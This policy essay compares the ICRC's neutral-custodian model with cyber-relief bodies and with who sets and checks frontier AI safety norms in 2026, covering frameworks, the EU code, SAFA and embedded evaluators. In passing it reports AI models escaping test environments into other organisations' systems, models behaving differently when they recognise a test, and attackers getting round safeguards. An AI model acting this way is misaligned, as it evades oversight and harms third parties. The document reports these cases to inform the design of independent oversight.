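In *Proposal for a Cyber-International Committee of the Red Cross*, Korzak and Lin (2018) suggested building a relief organisation around these companies. Its staff would help victims recover from major attacks, but only if both the victim and the host government agreed. They would not attribute attacks, because doing so was too politically sensitive. Korzak and Lin left some hard problems unresolved. A company might use a rescue to sell its products, and a promise not to do so would probably not reassure everyone. The attacking state might also retaliate against a company that repaired the damage.

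The CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in September 2019, tried to combine relief with investigation. Its main founding funders were Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy. Its first chief executive, Stéphane Duguin, came from Europol, the EU's police agency. Mandel (2019), in *CyberPeace Institute to Support Victims Harmed by Escalating Conflicts in Cyberspace*, listed its three tasks as helping victims, investigating attacks, and promoting international rules.

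Microsoft's *The CyberPeace Institute is helping NGOs defend themselves* (2025) says the company first imagined an organisation that would combine firms' data to identify attackers. The institute did investigate attacks, publishing research on those against hospitals and tracking others in the Ukraine war. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, signed its 2020 appeal to governments to stop attacks on healthcare. But the institute never became the body for judging who was responsible for attacks that Microsoft had described in 2017.

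Its most visible work today is free help for nonprofits. Through a volunteer programme, security professionals take on short assignments while keeping their jobs at private companies. They might check a website for weaknesses or help staff recover from an attack. Much of the work is basic, and some nonprofits had never switched on security features in products they already used.

By November 2026 the institute had renamed itself Protect.ngo, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *When Cyberattacks Target the Helpers*. Duguin told Xarxanet, a Catalan website for nonprofits, that the programme had mobilised over 1,800 volunteers to help more than 700 organisations. He valued the help given in 2025 at $9.5 million. The organisation still documents the harm attacks cause and uses the results to lobby governments. But Duguin explained the new name by calling "Protect" its "concrete mandate".

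Assistance was easier to establish because the people it served wanted it. A food charity has good reason to accept free help from a security expert, and no government has to admit guilt first. The ICRC's tracing work had gained it trust and access in the same way. The volunteers may earn similar trust for Protect.ngo, but trust from charities would not make Russia or the United States accept its verdict on an attack.

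### Could its sponsors be neutral?

The CyberPeace Institute says it operates free from direction or control by states, industry or anyone else. Its initial funding gave it some protection from such control. The core funders each pledged up to $5 million, and a spokesperson said none had provided more than a third of the total, according to MSSP Alert. By that measure, the institute was not much more dependent on any one donor than the ICRC is on the United States.

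The board was a bigger problem, because three of its eight original members worked for the main funders, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The ICRC gives its donors no seats. There is no good public evidence that Microsoft changed any of the institute's findings, but Smith was helping to govern a body that might have to investigate attacks on Microsoft's products. The obvious hard case would be an attack that succeeded because a funder had been slow to fix a flaw. The standards body that AI companies are planning could face the same problem.

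Microsoft abandoned its own neutrality after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 it suspended new sales in Russia, and it gave Ukraine extensive free technology and security help. Many people would say that it did the right thing, but in 2017 it had promised to protect customers everywhere, regardless of a government's politics. Its diplomats now say that much of their work is "pushing back against authoritarian visions", and they name Russia.

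The institute and Microsoft still work together on diplomacy. In 2026 they were jointly organising private discussions in Geneva with government representatives, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *CyberPeace Conversations* (2026). A foreign ministry that regards Microsoft as an opponent might reasonably question whether these discussions are independent of the company.

### The ICRC's rules for hackers

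The ICRC instead applied existing law to people who probably had not read it. Days after the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's digital minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army" and attack Russian targets online. Pro-Russian groups such as Killnet attacked Ukraine's supporters, and in early 2023 Killnet claimed attacks on hospital websites in the United States and Europe.

In October 2023 two ICRC advisers, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published eight rules for civilians who hack in connection with an armed conflict:

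- Do not direct cyberattacks at civilian objects.
- Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems indiscriminately.
- When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
- Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
- Do not attack anything that people need to survive, or that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam.
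- Do not threaten violence to terrorise civilians.
- Do not incite others to break international humanitarian law.
- Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

They also reminded states that they are responsible for hackers they direct, must not encourage violations, and must try to prevent and punish them. Hackers had a personal reason to care too, because taking a direct part in hostilities could make them lawful targets.

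The first replies, given to the BBC, were discouraging. Killnet's leader asked why he should listen to the Red Cross. Anonymous Sudan, another hacking group, called the rules "not viable". The IT Army had not decided whether to adopt them. Within days, however, Killnet's leader and the IT Army told the BBC that they would comply.

There is little sign that these promises changed what the groups did. That same weekend, after the Hamas attack of 7 October, Killnet announced that it would target Israeli government systems and claimed to have taken down a government website. Later in October, the IT Army claimed to have disrupted internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Those providers may have carried military traffic, but civilians depended on them too. American prosecutors say that Anonymous Sudan, which had made no promise, attacked a Los Angeles hospital in February 2024, forcing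 it to divert emergency patients for about eight hours.

These cases do not all prove a breach, because governments disagree about whether knocking a system offline without physical damage counts as an "attack" under the law of war. The ICRC thinks disabling a computer can be enough, while some states require physical damage. Nobody can count the hospitals that hackers left alone because of the rules. Still, groups whose members are anonymous risk almost nothing by promising restraint, and the ICRC cannot visit them again to check whether they kept their word.

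### A red cross for computers

A pilot can see from a red cross on a hospital's roof that the building is protected, but a hacker sees no such sign on the hospital's server. In 2022 the ICRC published a study of a "digital emblem" that would mark the computers and data of medical services and Red Cross organisations. The emblem would make existing legal protection visible rather than add to it, because attacking a hospital's systems is already unlawful.

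Researchers at ETH Zurich and other institutions worked on a digitally signed marker for protected systems. Software could check the signature to see which authority had vouched for the system. Attackers must also be able to look for the marker without being detected, or an army planning a lawful operation would refuse to check.

The main objection is that a marker could lead criminals to vulnerable hospitals. Supporters reply that attackers can usually identify a hospital already. An army could also misuse the emblem to shield its own servers, just as it could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. The signatures are meant to make that harder. A marker would not stop a self-spreading program unless the program's author had written it to check for one. One such program, WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals in 2017 and reached more than 300,000 computers in six hours.

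The ICRC knows that protected status may not keep hackers out. In January 2022 it disclosed that intruders had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war or disaster. A digital emblem would not have stopped someone who was specifically targeting that data.

States encouraged further work on the emblem at the International Conference in October 2024. To give it full legal effect, they would probably have to adopt a new protocol or change the technical annex to the first Additional Protocol. Microsoft's diplomats say the company is working on it with the ICRC. This seems a better role for a company than Digital Switzerland, since Microsoft can help build the emblem without having to be the neutral party itself.

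### Did the old custodian get a better hearing?

Smith took his proposal to the UN, ministers discussed it, and dozens of companies signed the accord. But Microsoft could not get governments to agree to new obligations or to an investigator they did not control. The ICRC, despite its age and mandate, had also failed to overcome that kind of resistance when it proposed regular meetings on compliance in 2015.

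The ICRC's advantage was in interpreting the law. The two advisers could tell hackers what it already required, and the hackers' leaders felt they had to answer. A new institute could have published the same eight rules, but a Killnet leader would probably have found them easier to ignore. The comparison with Microsoft is imperfect, because the ICRC was restating wartime law that states had accepted decades earlier, while Microsoft was asking for a new peacetime treaty. A custodian of AI norms would start closer to Microsoft's position, with few agreed rules to interpret.

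## Who sets and checks AI safety norms today?

Frontier developers wrote most of the AI safety norms in use in December 2026, and they do most of the checking themselves. The main exception is the European Union's rules, which legally bind these companies. Government institutes and private groups test some models, usually with the developer's permission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body of their own.

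### Who writes the norms?

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year (MLex, *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But these frameworks sometimes lacked truly independent audits, a clear statement of who decides, or numerical thresholds, without which an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model has exceeded a framework's limits.

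Developers can draw on outside wording and methods for their safety frameworks, but they choose what to adopt. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, offers free template text for a framework but warns that it does not believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels. Developers could also borrow from older international standards on managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison published by an AI governance group at Oxford, finds those standards more systematic than the companies' frameworks, but often abstract and too slow to keep up with frontier AI.

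On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The accord has four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models during training and use, an internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories have agreed on who should check a company's safeguards but not yet on what counts as good enough, and they plan to meet regularly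 to set those standards.

People outside the AI companies wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves the details to the code. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the member states endorsed it within weeks.

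Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework, tests for risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model, and reports to the AI Office on each model and on serious incidents. It must normally also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when it has searched and found nobody qualified. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by August 2025, and Meta had declined, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act in some other way, and the Commission can fine developers under the Act from August 2026.

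Experts drafted the code much as the ICRC had drafted treaties, but their job ended when the text was final. The ICRC went on to interpret those treaties, while the AI Office, a public regulator, has taken over the code.

Campaigners want governments to ban some uses and behaviours of AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to reach an international agreement on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the call and launched it during the UN General Assembly session that began in September 2025. The signatories include the CyberPeace Institute and more than 300 prominent people, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

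The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This presumably made it easier for people who disagree about the details to sign. It also meant that governments received a deadline but no draft text, whereas in 1864 Moynier and Dufour had sent them articles to amend. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), but that call did not ban anything.

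### Evidence without recommendations

Two groups of experts try to give governments a common set of facts. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, hosted by Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, independent experts write it, and governments nominate members of an advisory panel. The other group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the research.

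Neither body tells governments what to do. The International AI Safety Report "does not make specific policy recommendations" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore support the same report, but the experts who write it cannot say whether a developer has done enough. For instance, the second update reported that sophisticated attackers can often get round current safeguards, which is useful to others judging whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

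### Who checks the developers?

In the United States, the main public tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but no legal power to compel a test. The Handbook lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the subjects tested. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on agreements with developers.

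However, a government can have more influence than its formal powers give it. In the summer of 2026, American officials twice improvised restrictions over fears of cyberattacks, once for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and once for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A developer that knows officials may step in has a reason to cooperate with a voluntary government test, whereas private evaluators have no power to impose restrictions if a developer refuses.

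Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work on the developer's terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) explains that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator may therefore be barred from publishing a problem it finds, or lose access to the next model. Better access would not be enough, because there is no settled science of testing frontier models, whereas an ICRC delegate visiting detainees can recognise a beating or an overcrowded cell. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that experts disagree on the key risks and that even a well-designed test may not measure what its designers intended.

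Some evaluators now work inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, when OpenAI announced its first group. Amodei wrote that the White House Accord advocated "similar steps". But Mascellino describes the accord as asking for an external auditor or evaluator, and an auditor can work with much less access than an employee has.

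The case for embedding evaluators is that a test shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing. An evaluator who sees only the finished model could easily miss such an incident. An embedded evaluator might learn of it from staff or internal records, if the arrangement with the company covers those sources.

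The public institutes, the main private tester and the two scientific bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Legal form and founder | Powers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government office, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute | Tests models, but cannot compel a test | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government body, set up in 2023 | Tests models and researches risks | Voluntary agreements |
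| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 | Supervises developers; the Commission can fine them | Legal powers to request documents and evaluate models |
| METR | Private nonprofit founded by Beth Barnes | Tests models and publishes research; cannot order changes | By invitation, including as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with support from governments since 2023 | Summarises research | No right to inspect models |
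| UN scientific panel | 40 experts under a General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Summarises research | No right to inspect models |

Only the AI Office can insist on seeing a model, and it is not independent of government.

### A standards body run by the industry

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

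FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and the brokers pay for it. Under federal law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

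Hassabis wanted federal oversight for the AI body too, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Most of the money would come from the industry, because testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The plan would work roughly like this:

- The body sets benchmarks, and any developer whose model scores high enough counts as a "Frontier Lab".
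- Frontier Labs voluntarily share new models for review up to 30 days before release.
- The body and federal agencies test for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
- Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

At first the body would consult the labs when designing its tests. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Hassabis also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough. The rules would cover foreign and open models that met the benchmarks, and exempt weaker ones.

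Axios reported two days later that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, broadly agreed with Hassabis on outside testing before release and on an American-led body. The White House was soon reviewing a version in which the SEC would supervise the new body. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That makes it an obvious choice in legal terms, although its expertise is in finance.

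The White House version then stalled. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up AI safety organisation* (Li Jia, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The article is Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information. Stan writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang. According to Li, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

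OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start the body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

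Li lists four tasks planned for SAFA: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, setting qualifications for independent auditors, and working out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for all the testing that frontier models need, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. If SAFA did test unreleased models from every leading lab, it would become a prime target for spies, a danger that the Council on Foreign Relations raised about Hassabis's plan.

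The first round of assessments was not expected to cover Meta or many open-model developers, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Candidates for the leading posts reportedly included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a possible scientific adviser. The organisers had not yet contacted all the candidates. According to another Chinese report, JRJ's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said to be setting up AI safety standards body* (2026), they had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

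The plan copies FINRA's industry funding and self-regulation but leaves out the law that backs them. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, whereas a developer that left SAFA could, as far as the published plans show, go on selling its models. Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. SAFA could still be useful without any, since the ICRC cannot punish anyone either, but its influence would then depend on whether people outside the three companies trusted its judgement.

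Some people also doubted that AI needed another organisation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety standards. Someone who had been involved in the Forum's work said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about risk by creating a new body.

Five days after The Information's report, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined the three companies in signing the White House Accord. The six companies agreed to hold regular meetings, but it is unclear whether these will contribute to SAFA or compete with it. As of early December 2026, the three companies had not announced that SAFA had opened.

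### The public alternatives

Amodei's company is helping to plan SAFA, but he also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace for frontier development overall. A legal duty to admit embedded evaluators would make the biggest difference to monitoring, because a company could no longer withdraw their access.

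Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him arguing that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate, agrees with both points.

The companies' earlier proposals were less demanding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified outsider to publish a review of them. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's blueprint from the same month would make testing by CAISI compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release. Under that plan, the government would learn of a danger before the public did but would need some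 other power to act on it.

Members of Congress have proposed to go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three such proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
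| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harm their models cause |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not passed either.

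In all three proposals that Transformer compared, a public regulator would have the final say over whether a developer could release a model. A private body might test models or advise the regulator, but a developer that disliked the body's findings could appeal to officials with more power.

### Who can say what a promise means?

The table below lists the main sets of norms and the people who define, interpret and monitor each one.

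| Norm | Who defines it | Who interprets it | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, with evaluators it invites |
| The EU's AI Act and code | EU lawmakers wrote the Act; independent experts drafted the code | The AI Office, and ultimately the EU's courts | The AI Office, helped by developers' reports and outside evaluators |
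| California's transparency law | State lawmakers, though developers write the frameworks it covers | The state's attorney general and courts, if a case arises | State officials, largely from developers' reports |
| The White House Accord | The White House and the six companies | The companies | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees |
| International red lines | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
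| SAFA's planned standards | SAFA | Probably SAFA | Qualified outside auditors, and perhaps SAFA |

No independent body is responsible for interpreting AI safety norms, although outside experts helped define the EU code and private evaluators do some of the monitoring. When a developer and its critics disagree about what a safety promise requires, they have no recognised outsider to ask, except a regulator or a court where the law applies.

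In one such dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it thought this one could not. OpenAI had written the disputed requirement and acted on its own reading of it, though it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

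Under the California law, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can sue one that does not. A judge might then have to decide what an ambiguous promise means. The ruling would be authoritative, but it would come long after the model's release, and only if the attorney general chose to sue. The AI Office can act sooner and can say what the EU code requires, but it has no authority over promises that go beyond EU law or over models that a developer keeps out of Europe.

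Private groups already publish interpretations of the companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute grades the promises, and GovAI analyses new versions of the companies' frameworks. An evaluator who reviews a risk report, as Anthropic has proposed, also has to interpret the developer's framework before judging whether the report meets it. These interpretations are not binding, but neither is the ICRC's study of customary law, and judges still rely on it. No group has yet gained comparable standing on AI. The frameworks also change so often that a careful commentary on one might be out of date within months.

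Appia, a project OpenAI supports, could make some of this work more consistent. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that outsiders can use to check whether a company conforms. Auditors using common criteria would be less likely to interpret the same rule differently. Somebody would still have to settle cases the criteria don't cover.

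SAFA would come closest to filling the gap, because it plans to work out what developers must do to keep their existing promises. If it set a single definition of "sufficiently minimized", OpenAI could no longer rely only on its own reading without its competitors noticing. But the companies that made the promises would also have founded SAFA.

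## What threatens the independence of AI safety bodies?

An AI evaluator can lose its independence even if no developer founded or owns it. It may need a developer's permission to examine a model, and it may rely on a few large donors to pay its staff. Many of the people able to do the work come from the companies it tests. A government may also want a particular answer from it, as the Swiss government did from the ICRC in 1942.

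### Access by permission

Outsiders cannot learn everything about a model's risks by testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Evaluators therefore want to work inside the company, but this makes them depend on it even more, because it controls the building they work in, the computers they use and whom they can talk to.

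More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set out what such evaluators need in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They published this open letter on 18 September, days after the leaders of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. It lists five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
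- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to redact material, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
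- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

By early December 2026, no company had clearly met all five. Anthropic had come closest on access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes. But it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. The evidence for an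 alarming finding will often be sensitive, so this power could matter a great deal.

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture would meet the first condition only if it did no other significant business with Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, but the pilots the company agreed to in November offer less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish its results on that model. The public may therefore miss some of the most important evidence, since a model can be dangerous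 before its release.

Transluce did get some protections. It controls the text of its report, can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the board committee that oversees safety.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI's limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

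Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomes them, because nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone. His welcome seems fair for a first attempt, but because the access is voluntary, nobody can force OpenAI to widen it later.

Access is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).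 OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings could make other employees more cautious with evaluators either way. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them.

Evaluators can make a company's influence on their reviews easier to see. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI models automating AI research (METR, 2026). It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its assessment had changed.

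An evaluator that has published two reviews still needs a law, such as the one Amodei has proposed, to give it the right to return. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI backed a House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which at that stage would have required frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Under the EU's code, developers of the riskiest models are already supposed to give external evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, 2026).

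### Who pays the evaluators?

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses their models heavily without paying. METR's founder, Barnes, admitted that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this free access as an example.

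Her other example was that METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. That could cost METR a lot of money, because Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth.

Other evaluators set different limits on their funding. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits income from AI developers to 10% of its revenue and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Transluce has earned about 20% of its funding and hopes to grow that into a sustainable business, while using donations to help it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. Transluce takes no payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI pays for the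 computing.

Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, looks more like a supplier. It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent check in the way METR's might.

Philanthropy creates a different dependence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay from 2026, estimates that one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, directs 30 to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The essay reports finding no evidence that he had influenced any grant. Its estimates should be read with caution because it contradicts itself about what one of its totals covers.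 It is more persuasive on how quickly funding can stop. Redwood Research, a group that tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The cause of the drop is unclear, but a group with such unstable revenue would have good reason to worry about offending a large donor.

The essay also describes a case where a financial tie doesn't seem to have softened the findings. SaferAI, which grades AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7.

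### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose taking the choice and payment of evaluators away from developers. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms directly. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help fund them from industry fees, and assign them to audits. Developers could no longer shop around for a friendly firm, and new firms could enter the market without first winning a developer's trust.

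The fees would be voluntary, so a developer that feared an honest audit might not join. Congress could require every frontier developer to take part, as it requires stockbrokers to join FINRA, but companies would probably fight that harder.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a similar arrangement on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid themselves. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors had not taken some of them.

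The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and chose half the plants in each region at random for a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a check was 20%, but not when one would come.
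- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where the regulator was less likely to notice them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants stood to lose the most from an honest report.

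Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on plants under the new system. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from picking more honest auditors.

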